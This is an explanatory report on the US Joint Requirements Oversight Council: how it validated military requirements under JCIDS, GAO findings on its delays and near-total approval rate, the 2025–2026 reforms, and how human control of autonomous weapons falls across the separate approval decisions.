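# The Joint Requirements Oversight Council and human approval of new US weapons, including autonomous ones

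## What is the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, and where does it stand between a military need and a weapon in use?

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC) is a board of senior US military officers that advises on needs the armed forces share. It is part of the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Congress wrote the council into law in 1996 and has amended that law many times since, most recently in December 2025.

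For most of its history, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved military requirements, many of them for weapons, such as how far a missile had to fly or whether one service's radios had to work with another's. These were judgements about need, and the council has never approved the deployment of new weapons, though people often describe it as doing so. If the council agreed that the Navy needed a longer-range missile, other officials still decided whether to buy, test, deploy and fire one, often years later and under different rules, and several of them could say no after the council had said yes. Since January 2026 the council no longer validates the services' own requirements, though it does approve certain urgent requests from combatant commanders, the officers who command US forces in a region or for a function.

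A *requirement* is a formal statement of what a force must be able to do or how well a system must perform. Staff officers write it before or during development. *Validation* is a formal finding that a requirement is real and properly stated. It does not authorize anyone to buy, field or use a weapon. *Fielding* means delivering a system to operational units. "Deployment" can mean fielding, sending a unit abroad, or using a weapon in combat, and this ambiguity probably causes some of the confusion about the council.

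### Members, advisers and lower boards

Under the U.S. Code's section *Joint Requirements Oversight Council*, the council has six members. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, chairs it; since October 2025 that has been General Christopher Mahoney of the Marine Corps. The other five are four-star officers, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and in practice each is the second-in-command of a service. The council's charter adds the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs selects the service members after consulting the Secretary of Defense, from names that the civilian heads of the military departments put forward. (Strictly, the clause on selection omits the Space Force seat, which Congress added in 2021, apparently without going back to amend the clause.)

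So the officers who weigh the common needs of the forces also help run the services that compete for the money, which gives them both knowledge of the subject and an interest in the decision. Congress has not tried to remove that interest, but it requires the Vice Chairman to report any member's dissent when making a recommendation to the Chairman.

The advisers are mostly civilians. They include the under secretaries of defense for policy, for intelligence and security, and for acquisition and sustainment, along with the Department's comptroller, its director of cost assessment and its director of operational testing. The under secretary for research and engineering has a larger role as chief technical adviser and helps judge whether a requirement is technically feasible. A combatant commander also advises the council when a matter affects that command.

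Congress has also ranked the opinions that the council must hear, and it changed the ranking in December 2025. The U.S. Code previously required the council to "strongly consider" the views of the service chiefs, who head the services, but only to "consider" input from the combatant commanders. Now the council must strongly consider input from the commanders, who have to fight with the forces that exist now, and consider the views of the chiefs, who build future forces. It must also seek private companies' views on what the commercial market already offers. Because the council's meetings are closed, it is hard to say how much difference the change in ranking makes.

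Two levels of boards review matters for the council. The Functional Capabilities Boards each cover one area of military activity, such as logistics or force protection, and do the first detailed review. The Joint Capabilities Board, above them, settles what it can and sends the rest to the council.

The council advises the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who may make a recommendation to the Secretary of Defense. If the Secretary approves the recommendation, the Department must give the supporting analysis to the defence committees of Congress. Operational orders run from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, so neither the Chairman nor the Vice Chairman commands forces in the field. The council's role is mostly advisory and it is outside the chain of command, which is reason enough to doubt that it could send a weapon into battle.

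### From a stated need to a weapon in use

An armed drone may begin with a combatant commander's report that small, fast boats are slipping through a strait at night and that no aircraft in the region can watch the water long enough to catch them. If the problem extends across the joint force and makes an assigned military objective harder to achieve, the council may list it as a "joint operational problem" and rank it against the others.

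Someone then writes a requirement that the drone stay up for 24 hours, distinguish a fishing boat from an armed one at ten kilometres and carry two small missiles. If only one service will own the drone, the chief of that service is responsible for the requirement. The council can recommend requirements for the joint force, though Congress now wants it to describe the problem and leave the design open.

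The drone then needs funding. The services and the Secretary of Defense put together a budget request, the President sends it to Congress, and Congress decides whether to appropriate the money. If it does, an acquisition official (someone with authority to run purchases for the Department) starts a programme and a company builds prototypes. Testers find out whether the drone works when ordinary crews fly it in realistic conditions. Lawyers examine the weapon against the law of war, which forbids arms that by their nature cause needless suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target. If all goes well, the service fields the drone and a squadron learns to fly it.

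Nobody has yet attacked a boat. For that a commander must order the drone's use in an operation, and an operator must employ it.

Real programmes follow this sequence less neatly. Testing starts long before development ends, and in an urgent purchase officials may complete every step within months. The decisions remain separate even when they overlap or come close together, and different people are responsible for them.

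| Decision | Who makes it | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| State a need and rank it (council acts) | Combatant commanders and services state needs; the council ranks the joint operational problems | The problem's place on the joint list, though a service may still pursue it alone |
| Approve a requirement (council acts on joint and urgent ones) | The service chief for a service's own requirement; the council recommends joint requirements and approves urgent requests from combatant commanders | The formal case for a programme, until someone rewrites it |
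| Assign money | The Secretary of Defense and the President propose; Congress appropriates | Spending, and with it the programme |
| Start a programme | An acquisition official | Contracts for development and production |
| Test the system | Test organisations in the services; the director of operational testing oversees the larger programmes | Usually nothing directly: testers report, and acquisition officials decide whether to go on |
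| Review its legality | Lawyers of the service or the Department | Purchase and fielding of that weapon |
| Field the system | The service and its acquisition officials, with top officials as well for certain autonomous weapons | Delivery to operational units |
| Order its use | The President and the Secretary of Defense for an operation; commanders within it | That operation or that strike, while the weapon stays in the inventory |
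| Employ it | The operator or crew | One engagement |

The council acts at the top of the table, but Congress also requires it to review the requirements of a large programme again after severe cost overruns. Refusals further down the table stop less. Congress can end a weapon for good by withholding money, whereas an operator who holds fire spares one boat on one night. But the operator's refusal is better informed, because the operator can see the specific boat, while the council had only a category of boats to consider years earlier.

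### Validation, fielding and the use of force

When a military authority validates the drone's requirement, the Department has agreed that it needs to watch a strait for 24 hours at a stretch and strike what it finds there, but it does not yet have a drone. Once the service has authorised fielding of that type of drone and has the aircraft, crews may train with them and maintain them, but may not attack anyone. They may use force only when a commander, acting under the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire), approves an attack. That approval covers a particular act against a particular target or class of targets, in circumstances that nobody could have described in detail when the requirement was written.

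Approval at one stage therefore does not ensure success at the next. A drone built to meet a valid requirement can still fail its tests. More important for anyone who looks to the council as a safeguard, a weapon can reach combat without the council ever having judged its requirement, because the services now approve their own.

A recent memorandum on counter-drone systems shows how separate these permissions are. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed it on 28 September 2026 to get the systems to operators faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it addressed four requirements: authority to operate a system and connect it to military networks, access to radio spectrum, safety review and legal review. A system could meet one of these and still be held up by another. One of the memorandum's principles is that buying, testing or delivering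 a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes permissions and training as well as hardware. The Department said that the memorandum did not change its rules on operational use, so the decision to fire was unaffected.

Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on an official Department website, reported that commanders and operators who authorise, direct or carry out the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care. They must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. US forces choose targets using procedures set out in a separate manual, the doctrine on joint targeting. The Department revised it in April 2026 without any public announcement, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military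 Targets*, a Bloomberg report. According to the revised text, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI may initiate them while a human monitors. A requirement for a drone could be sound without covering any of this.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The approvals a weapon needs depend a good deal on whether a human picks each target. The American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Other countries may use different definitions; the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

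An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It searches an area for emissions from air-defence radars and dives into a radar when it finds one. The people who launch a Harpy choose the area and the time, but not which radar it attacks.

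A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, is intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a soldier using the Javelin anti-tank missile selects a tank in the sight, locks the missile on to it and fires. The missile then steers itself, so the soldier can take cover.

An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that people can interrupt. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, can detect an incoming missile and open fire by itself while sailors watch, ready to stop it. The directive counts Phalanx as autonomous even though sailors can stop it, because no one has to act before it fires. Autonomous weapons don't have to use artificial intelligence in the current sense, and Phalanx entered service around 1980. Garamone quotes a defence official as saying that not all autonomous weapons will use AI.

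The drone over the strait could fall under any of these descriptions. It would be semi-autonomous if the crew picked out each boat and the missile homed in on it, and autonomous if software searched the strait and attacked whatever it classified as an armed boat. If the crew could watch the software on a screen and abort an attack, the drone would be operator-supervised. Its ability to fly itself from one point to another doesn't matter, because the definitions depend on how targets are selected and engaged. The requirement described earlier (24 hours in the air, boats told apart at ten kilometres, two missiles) would fit all three versions, so an authority could approve it without having settled who, or what, chooses the boat.

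Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend on how it is used. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only what the operator selected. The same missile, fired with less care into a crowded sea, would fit the label poorly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons able to run autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous by policy alone. A human chooses the targets of such a weapon because of an instruction, which a commander or a later Secretary of Defense might change much faster than an engineer could redesign the weapon.

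*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the drone might be an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft and the autonomous weapon a program on a headquarters server. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 definitions remain the published ones.

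## How did the council validate requirements before 2026, and did its validation restrain anything?

In 1984 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up the council's forerunner, the Joint Requirements and Management Board, to look for overlaps among the weapons each service was planning on its own. The board took its present name in 1986, the year Congress created the post of Vice Chairman. For the next ten years the Department of Defense could have abolished the council, but a 1996 law took that power away from the Secretary of Defense.

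The services continued to draw up requirements to suit their own plans, and the resulting weapons often duplicated one another or could not work together. In a 2002 memorandum, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld complained that the system continued to "require things that ought not to be required" while leaving out things that the forces needed. The complaint appears in *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction dated 24 June 2003 introduced a new process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which lasted until January 2026. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018) describes JCIDS as the council's primary means of carrying out its legal duties to the Chairman.

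### From a gap to a signed memorandum

Suppose the Navy had wanted the drone over the strait while JCIDS was in force. As the *sponsor*, the organisation that writes a requirement and argues for it, the Navy would first have studied what its existing forces could not do. Officials told GAO that this study and the sponsor's own approvals could take a year or more. The Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, would have started timing its review only after that.

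The first document was the *initial capabilities document*. It compared what the forces could do with what they needed to do, explained how the gap affected operations, and proposed ways to close it. For the Navy, the gap would have been the boats that got through at night. A new aircraft was one possible solution, but so were more patrols or better training, because JCIDS allowed solutions that involved no new equipment.

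A Joint Staff official known as the gatekeeper checked the document's format and decided who would give it final approval. GAO's 2021 audit, *Weapon System Requirements*, reports that until 2018 this decision depended on the programme's expected cost. The council handled the largest programmes, those expected to cost more than $525 million to develop and test or more than $3.07 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The Joint Capabilities Board handled the next tier, and the service chiefs approved the rest.

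Cost analysts, testers, acquisition officials and other interested offices then commented on the document, marking each comment as critical, substantive or administrative (about grammar, for example). The sponsor tried to satisfy those who had made critical or substantive comments, either by rewriting the document or by meeting them to debate it. The guidance allowed 30 days for this.

The document next went through a Functional Capabilities Board and then the Joint Capabilities Board before reaching the council. If the members agreed to validate it, a signed memorandum recorded their decision. The Department could then compare possible solutions in a study called an analysis of alternatives and choose a preferred concept.

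Before full development began, the sponsor sent a second document, the *capability development document*, through the same steps. It described a particular system and set out performance measures that testers could check, how many systems were needed and by when. The most important measures were the *key performance parameters*, each with a minimum value and often a more ambitious one. The drone's minimum might have been 24 hours in the air, with a goal of 30. From 2018, sponsors had to address crew protection, survival under attack, upkeep and energy use in these parameters, or explain why a subject did not apply.

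Specialists also had to certify parts of the document. The flow chart in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues, 2022) shows the Joint Staff's intelligence, logistics and communications directorates giving their certifications within the joint review. Munitions also needed a weapon safety endorsement, which concerned the risk that a weapon posed to the forces handling it. The drone's missiles, for example, might have to travel in another service's trucks or sit in a ship's magazine near powerful radars without going off. The endorsement did not address the risk of the drone attacking the wrong boat.

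In the early years, sponsors had to finish a third document before production, but by 2008 they could skip it if the programme was on track and nothing had changed.

A larger change came in November 2018, on the orders of Congress, which thought the council was taking too long. Who validated a capability development document now depended on whether it contained a "joint performance requirement", one that mattered to more than one service or allowed systems to work together, rather than on cost. The sponsor gave a recommendation on whether its own document contained one, which the gatekeeper could overrule. A document without one went back to the service, whose chief could approve it alone. The council might still have seen the Navy's drone if it had to share data over joint networks. Otherwise, the Navy could have validated a very expensive aircraft by itself, more than seven years before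 the council stopped validating the services' requirements altogether.

### What a validated requirement could fix about autonomy

The Navy could have written human control into the drone's key performance parameters. For example, it could have required that an operator be able to abort an attack until two seconds before impact, or that the aircraft turn for home if it lost its radio link. Testers can measure both. Once the council had validated such a parameter, the programme would have had to meet it, and the sponsor could not have quietly dropped it because the software was late.

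But the sponsor had to think of including the choice of targets, because it was not one of the four compulsory subjects. According to GAO's summary of the 2018 guidance, a capability development document should cover the capability gap, the measures of performance, and the quantities and dates. The summary lists no separate heading for autonomy or operator controls. A reviewer could have raised either in a critical comment, but the process did not require anyone to.

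A performance parameter is also a minimum, which a weapon may exceed. To rule out a drone that chose which boats to attack, the sponsor would have had to write a limit on what the drone could do, and requirements writers mostly ask for more capability. Validation also did not freeze the design. In 2015, service chiefs told GAO they were concerned that acquisition officials changed or added requirements after validation, which increased both a system's capabilities and its cost. Other rules, especially Directive 3000.09, might have caught an autonomous mode that somebody added later, but a validated requirement that did not mention autonomy would not have.

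### How often the council refused

In its 2008 audit, GAO tracked the proposals important enough to need the council's own approval. Sponsors had submitted 203 of them since 2003, counting both initial capabilities documents and capability development documents. The council had validated all 140 that had completed the process. Another 57 were still under review, and the remaining six were inactive because sponsors had never resubmitted them after reviewers sent them back.

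The council had not formally rejected a proposal in about five years, over autonomy or anything else. That slightly understates how much validation restrained sponsors, because reviewers returned some documents whose analysis didn't justify the gap or the proposed solution. Sponsors usually fixed these and resubmitted them, but six proposals went no further, about 4 per cent of those no longer under review. Officers may also have held back weak proposals that they did not expect to pass, which a count of submissions would not include. Still, the audit shows that a sponsor who persisted could expect approval.

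The council could approve part of a requirement and leave out the rest. For example, the Navy wanted a fast ship to carry troops and supplies into shallow waters, and the command responsible for special forces asked that the V-22, a large tilt-rotor aircraft, be able to land on it. This would have required a major redesign and delayed the ship by several years. The council agreed that the special forces' need was valid, but approved the ship without that capability and asked for a study of how to meet the need later. This restraint was useful, but it also shows that the council could call a need valid without requiring the new ship to meet it.

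Reviewers sometimes combined the services' plans too. When the Navy proposed a precision landing system for its aircraft carriers, the review board noticed that the Air Force had a similar need and found that one proposal could serve both. Officials told GAO that such reviews otherwise had little influence. The Army's Warrior drone closely resembled the Air Force's Predator, yet the Army gave the Predator's manufacturer a separate contract to develop it, although the council was supposed to prevent such duplication.

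Part of the trouble was staffing. The Army and the Air Force told the auditors that they had several hundred staff working on future capabilities, while most Functional Capabilities Boards had 12 or fewer. Some of the boards' representatives admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge whether a proposal was technically feasible or what it would cost. Boards that small could not thoroughly challenge a study on which a service had spent several million dollars. The services had sponsored 60 of 90 initial capabilities documents, compared with 12 from the combatant commands.

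Between 2000 and 2007, the cost of finishing the Department's major weapons rose from about four times the annual money available for them to almost six times. The council did not set budgets, and the wars of those years also raised costs, so the council can't be blamed for the whole increase. But JCIDS was supposed to help senior officials choose among needs, and officials acknowledged that nobody ranked the proposals against one another. Validated proposals also became harder to stop as they advanced. Of the programmes that GAO had examined in earlier work, 80 per cent had no major review before they entered the acquisition system at the start of full development, and by then a service had a budget and supporters for its weapon.

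In 2009 Congress told the council to make sure that cost and schedule were weighed against performance. GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011) examined the documents that the council reviewed in fiscal 2010, the first full year after that law, and found that the council still did not rank requirements or look for redundancy across proposed programmes. Army, Navy and Air Force officials said that a clearer idea of the council's priorities would help them plan their budgets.

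### Three hundred days or eight hundred

The council refused almost nothing, but it made sponsors wait. Both sides of the argument have tended to understate how hard it is to establish the length of that wait. The Joint Staff's 2026 manual for the process that succeeded JCIDS gives an average of about 300 days, while critics' accounts give 800. Both figures can be roughly right, because they seem to measure different things.

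The lower figure is consistent with how long a single document spent under review. In 2008 GAO found that the initial capabilities documents the council validated had taken an average of 319 days, and the capability development documents it validated had taken 242. These averages slightly understate the delay because they exclude documents still under review, which had already waited well over 400 days.

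The higher figure probably comes from Mansouri and colleagues, who worked at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a university centre that advises the Department. Congress had asked for ways to speed up JCIDS, and the Department asked the centre to model it. The Joint Staff supplied the dates on which 20 Navy documents, submitted between 2016 and 2021, had entered and left each stage. The researchers used these dates to model an initial capabilities document followed by a capability development document, and calculated an average of 852 days from preparation to validation. They could not see the classified documents or tell complicated programmes from simple ones. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024) later reported an average of 336 days for the capability development document alone.

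| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 103 days | Target for reviewing one capability development document | Joint Staff guidance |
| 242 days | Average for one validated capability development document | GAO, proposals from 2003 to 2008 |
| 319 days | Average for one validated initial capabilities document | GAO, proposals from 2003 to 2008 |
| About 300 days | Average time for validation under JCIDS | Joint Staff, 2026 manual |
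| 336 days | Average for one capability development document | Acquisition Innovation Research Center, Navy sample |
| 852 days | Average for preparing and validating both documents in turn | Mansouri and colleagues, model built on 20 Navy documents |

All of this depends on the Joint Staff's records, which GAO found unreliable in 2021. GAO compared the dates in the Joint Staff's database with the sponsors' own records for 12 capability development documents, five each from the Army and the Air Force and two from the Navy. The sample was illustrative, so the results can't be generalised to the whole process. For one programme, the database showed a review more than nine times as long as the sponsor's records did. It also showed no Navy programmes validated between 2018 and October 2020, although the Navy knew of three.

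When someone opened a document that the council had already validated, the database could replace the validation date with the date of opening. The database also showed a review of about 800 days for an Army programme that the Army had withdrawn from JCIDS and that should have had no review time. Mansouri and colleagues drew their 20 Navy documents from the same database. If any of those validation dates were overwritten, the figure of 852 days is too high by an unknown amount. *Modernizing Defense Requirements for the 21st Century*, an essay that argues for reform, cites GAO for validations of more than 1,000 days but does not dwell on the audit's main finding, that such timings were unreliable.

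The Joint Staff set the 103-day target without measuring how long any actual reviews took, and none of the sampled documents met it. Joint Staff officials said that resolving comments took the longest. The sponsors, who had to resolve them, told GAO that they did not consider this a hindrance and that the comments improved their documents. The services also caused some of the delay. The Air Force and the Navy held internal reviews during the joint process, which added to its measured length, whereas the Army held its review beforehand.

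Delays in validation restrained weapons somewhat, but they slowed good and bad proposals alike, and a determined service could avoid them. The Army bypassed the normal process entirely to buy a $2 billion satellite communications network for its troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The troops got better communications, and the programme received much less oversight than was usual for one of its size. Commanders could also submit urgent requests through a separate, faster process.

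### The argument over abolition

Calls to replace JCIDS began soon after it was created. In 2006 an official panel on acquisition recommended a process led by the combatant commands, in which the services would compete to offer solutions. The Defense Business Board (2008), which advises the Secretary of Defense on management, judged the existing process "neither effective nor adequate" for meeting joint needs in time.

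*Required to Fail*, a February 2025 report by Patt and Greenwalt for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for abolishing JCIDS. Bill Greenwalt had been the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy. The two argued that JCIDS had survived at least ten failed attempts at reform and could not be fixed, Defense News reported in *Burn it down* (2025). They objected to more than its slowness, calling the process "a burdensome layer of ceremony" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*) and arguing that the decisions that shaped the forces were made elsewhere. They wanted needs to emerge from below instead, through funded experiments. In an opinion article for Breaking Defense (2025), they added that the aim should be competence as well as savings.

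The GAO audits support much of the critics' case. The council approved everything it finished reviewing and ranked none of it, so it added time while making few choices. The figures on delay are weaker evidence than the critics' confidence suggests, but their case would hold even if reviews took 300 days instead of 800, because that is still a long wait for an almost certain approval.

Abolition may not have been the only remedy. Mansouri and colleagues estimated that merging the two documents would cut the average time from 852 days to 444, and that wider use of the special forces' own short form would bring it down to 309. The estimates came from a model built on thin data, and the researchers said the gains needed further study. Patt and Greenwalt could reply that people had been promising such gains since about 2006. Patt and Greenwalt got most of what they wanted within the year, when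 a memorandum and then a law ended JCIDS.

The case for keeping some joint check is that the services, left alone, can buy equipment that doesn't work together. Mansouri and colleagues cite the second battle of Fallujah, in Iraq in November and December 2004, where soldiers and marines fought side by side but struggled to communicate. The Army used radios while the Marines relied mainly on internet chat, and the Marines changed their frequencies and codes on a schedule that the Army resisted. Each service had made a reasonable choice for itself, and the problem appeared only when they had to fight in the same city. Speeding up the services' purchases would not fix this problem and could make it worse. An article from NDU Press (2018), the National Defense University's publisher, similarly argued of acquisition reform in general that efficiency alone would not produce a more integrated force.

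Fallujah is poor evidence for JCIDS itself, which was a year old at the time and could hardly have replaced the radios. The Warrior drone is harder for defenders of JCIDS to explain, because the Army and the Air Force pursued separate drones while JCIDS was running. The case is a good argument for having someone with the authority to stop two services from buying much the same aircraft, but not for JCIDS, which was supposed to prevent this.

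## What does the council decide now?

The council now mainly ranks joint operational problems by importance. It does this each year, and other bodies use the ranking to direct experiments and money. It still reviews requirements that a service has written for itself, but only after the service has approved them, and the service can go ahead without the council's endorsement. It also recommends requirements for the joint force and approves urgent requests from combatant commanders under a separate procedure.

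This arrangement began with a memorandum that the Department's two most senior civilians signed in August 2025. Congress rewrote the law on the council that December, and a new charter and manual followed in January 2026.

### The memorandum of August 2025

In April 2025 President Trump called for a full review of JCIDS in an executive order on defence buying. Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed the resulting memorandum on 20 August, although the public copy is dated 7 November. The memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), required the Vice Chairman to start dismantling JCIDS at once and to direct the council to stop validating the services' requirements "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

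That qualification was necessary because a statute still gave the council a role in validating requirements, and Hegseth and Feinberg couldn't repeal it by changing the Department's procedures. Section 181 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as it then stood, required the council to help the Chairman validate joint requirements that the military departments had developed. The council also had to help determine whether a capability proposed by a service filled a gap in what the joint force could do.

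However, they had more freedom than this suggests. The same section already made each service chief responsible for that service's performance requirements, and most of these did not need the council's validation. The main exception was the "joint performance requirement". JCIDS had added a good deal of procedure to this fairly modest legal duty, and the Department could remove that procedure on its own.

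Until the law changed, the memorandum let a document count as containing a joint performance requirement only if the Vice Chairman signed a separate memorandum citing the legal basis and explaining why the classification was necessary. Previously, the gatekeeper had decided how to classify documents. Under the interim rule, the Joint Staff had 15 days to settle the matter, with one round of comments, and had to return all other documents to the service without acting on them. Requiring the Vice Chairman to justify each case in writing must have discouraged all but the clearest ones.

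The interim rule may not have done everything the law required, though Congress made the question moot within four months. The clause on gaps covered any capability that a service proposed, even one with no joint performance requirement. The Department could answer that checking whether a weapon fills a gap is different from validating its range or endurance, and that the law left those details to the service chiefs.

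### What Congress changed in December 2025

Section 1811 of the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, replaced the council's list of seven tasks with a new list of nine. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress also rewrote the subsection on the services' responsibility for their own requirements and removed the definitions of "performance requirement" and "joint performance requirement".

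| Subject | Section 181 before 18 December 2025 | Section 181 since then |
|---|---|---|
| What the council ranks | Gaps in joint military capabilities | Joint operational problems, compiled with the combatant commanders |
| Threats and trends | Increase awareness of them, in order to address gaps and validate joint requirements | Evaluate them, in order to understand the problems and shape the design of the joint force |
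| Existing forces | Assess joint military capabilities | Review and assess them continuously |
| The term for a shared requirement | Joint performance requirement | Joint capability requirement |
| When the council must hear combatant commanders | On two of its seven tasks | On its whole mission |
| How the law describes the service chiefs | "Customers" of the acquisition system | "End users" of what that system delivers |
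| Analytical help | Operations research, systems analysis and cost estimation | Wider support, including mission engineering |

The change from gaps to problems affects what the council discusses. A gap is a shortfall in equipment or skill, so describing one already suggests a solution. For example, the gap "The Navy lacks an aircraft that can watch the strait for 24 hours" suggests an aircraft. The problem "Armed boats get through the strait at night" allows more solutions. The Navy might use a drone, another service might put radars on the shore, or a commander might change the patrol schedule.

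The new term for a shared requirement, "joint capability requirement", follows the same logic. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §181*, an unofficial guide to the statute, summarises it as a capability critical to fixing a joint operational problem. The older term referred to an attribute of a particular system, such as the radio standard it had to use. So the council's focus has moved from how well a weapon must perform to what the whole force must be able to do.

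Congress also repealed several older provisions outside section 181. One, from 2009, made the Secretary of Defense check that the council had considered cost, schedule and performance together whenever it recommended a new joint requirement. Another put the director of cost assessment in charge of the guidance for studies of alternatives to those requirements. The 2009 provision had been partly obsolete since 2016, when Congress rewrote section 181 and removed a clause that the provision cited. Even so, its repeal removed a check on the quality of the council's advice.

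In a smaller change, the council no longer has to "strongly consider" the views of the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau on the Guard's work in homeland defence and civil emergencies. It now only has to consider them.

### The charter and manual of January 2026

The memorandum gave the Joint Staff 120 days to withdraw the JCIDS instructions. That period, counted from 20 August, ended on 18 December, the day the defence act became law. The new charter and manual are dated four weeks later, 15 January 2026, and both were revised on 5 August.

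The manual sets out the Joint Force Requirements Process, which replaced JCIDS. It states that the council "will not act as a gatekeeper" for the services' own requirements, which now need only the approval of the service concerned.

### How a ranking becomes money

The council ranked almost nothing under JCIDS, and it did not control budgets. Hegseth and Feinberg tried to fix both weaknesses in one memorandum, which made the council the Department's only forum for ranking "key operational problems" and linked the ranking to a new board, a new office and a reserve of money.

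The council's first decision is how to rank problems, which it draws from the national defence strategy, the Joint Staff's concept of how the forces should fight together, and its work on the design of the future force. Under the amended law, the council compiles and refines these problems with the combatant commanders. It then ranks them and updates the list every year, along with the capabilities missing for each problem.

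The council's members now have to rank problems, which means placing some services' priorities below others'. When they validated requirements, they could approve every one without any service losing anything, because one approval did not prevent another. Members who also help to run the services can still get round a ranking by trading favours, or by describing a problem so broadly that every service's favourite programme seems to address it.

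The top problems then go to the *Mission Engineering and Integration Activity*, an office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Mission engineering means studying a whole operation, from finding a target to returning home, to see which mix of equipment and methods would work best. The office must describe each problem to companies in a form they are allowed to see, and organise experiments with equipment from companies and the services. For the strait, it might test the Navy's drone beside a commercial sensor buoy and an Army radar, and find that the buoy and radar together detect most of the boats. It would also look for ways to connect equipment that the services already own.

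The office reports its results to the *Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board*, which the Vice Chairman and the Deputy Secretary co-chair. In each budget cycle, the board considers the highest-ranked problems and any other subjects its chairs nominate. It can recommend that the Department start, change or end a programme. Unless the Deputy Secretary directs otherwise, the chairs' joint decisions go into the budget the Department is preparing without further review.

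Some of the money comes from the *Joint Acceleration Reserve*. Each year the Department tells the services how much they may plan to spend. The director of cost assessment now proposes holding back part of the total, and later allocates it according to the board's decisions. If the board chose the buoy and the radar, money from the reserve would go into the budgets of the services buying them. The reserve is meant to fund equipment through what defence officials call the "valley of death", the period after a successful prototype when no service has yet budgeted for production.

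How much the ranking matters will depend largely on the size of the reserve, which the Office of the Secretary of War did not set. If the reserve is small, the services can seek the money for side projects and leave their main plans unchanged. A large reserve would take money from programmes the services had already promised to fund, and they would resist it. Congress must appropriate the money either way, and it may not share the board's preferences.

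The board may also, "by exception", single out one service's requirement or activity to be modified or terminated. This power affects the budget directly, unlike the council's old validation power, which looked formidable but stopped very little. However, it belongs to the board, which the Vice Chairman shares with a civilian who keeps the final legal authority over resources. The council's other members have no guaranteed part in it. The memorandum left the board's membership to a charter and had the board's secretaries choose advisers for each meeting. The director of operational testing, who advises the council by law, might therefore be absent when the board decides to start a programme.

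### Reviewing a requirement after the service has approved it

If the Navy goes ahead with its own armed drone, the Chief of Naval Operations approves the requirement and the Navy sends the approved document to the Joint Staff. The memorandum also requires the services to share programme data and their plans for future forces, so that reviewers can see how a requirement fits with other programmes and plans.

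The target for the joint review is 55 business days. JCIDS reviews missed their target, so the new one is not good evidence of how long reviews will take. Under JCIDS, a late review held up the service. Now, if the Navy continues its programme during the review, a delay mostly weakens the council, because its advice may arrive after the Navy has chosen a contractor.

The review ends with a memorandum in which the council can endorse all, some or none of the requirement. The council can also record its members' disagreements, make recommendations and set "tripwires", which are limits that trigger another review if a programme crosses them. Tripwires have traditionally concerned cost, delay and the number of systems to be bought.

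The council might endorse the requirements that the drone stay in the air for 24 hours and tell boats apart, but decline to endorse the missiles because the Air Force already has a suitable aircraft nearby. It might also ask to see the programme again if its cost rises by a quarter. The Air Force's member might dissent from the endorsement, arguing that the whole drone is unnecessary. None of this would cancel the Navy's approval, so the Navy could read the council's memorandum and still build the drone with its missiles.

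A service may be unwise to ignore the council's refusal to endorse its requirement. The Vice Chairman, who chairs the council, also co-chairs the board that can recommend ending the programme, so the service may have to defend the same requirement to the same officer a few months later, with money at stake. The council's opinion could therefore carry more weight than its legal force suggests, but only if the Vice Chairman is willing to give up time and goodwill to fight a service. GAO's account of the JCIDS years gives little reason to expect many such fights.

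The council can also review a requirement as an exception to the normal process. The Joint Staff still takes part in *capability portfolio* reviews, which examine a group of related programmes, such as everything the forces use against incoming missiles. These reviews seem better suited to catching duplication than examining one document at a time. Anyone comparing the Warrior and Predator programmes could have seen that they were similar.

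### Where human control might enter

The memorandum does not mention autonomous weapons, human judgement or Directive 3000.09, and neither did the version of section 181 that Congress replaced. The Department sets its policy on autonomous weapons elsewhere, and nothing in the memorandum relaxes that policy. The officials who designed the reform were thinking about speed. They told every organisation in the Department to ask whether it was accelerating the delivery of capabilities that work together and solve the most pressing problems, and to expect changes if it was not.

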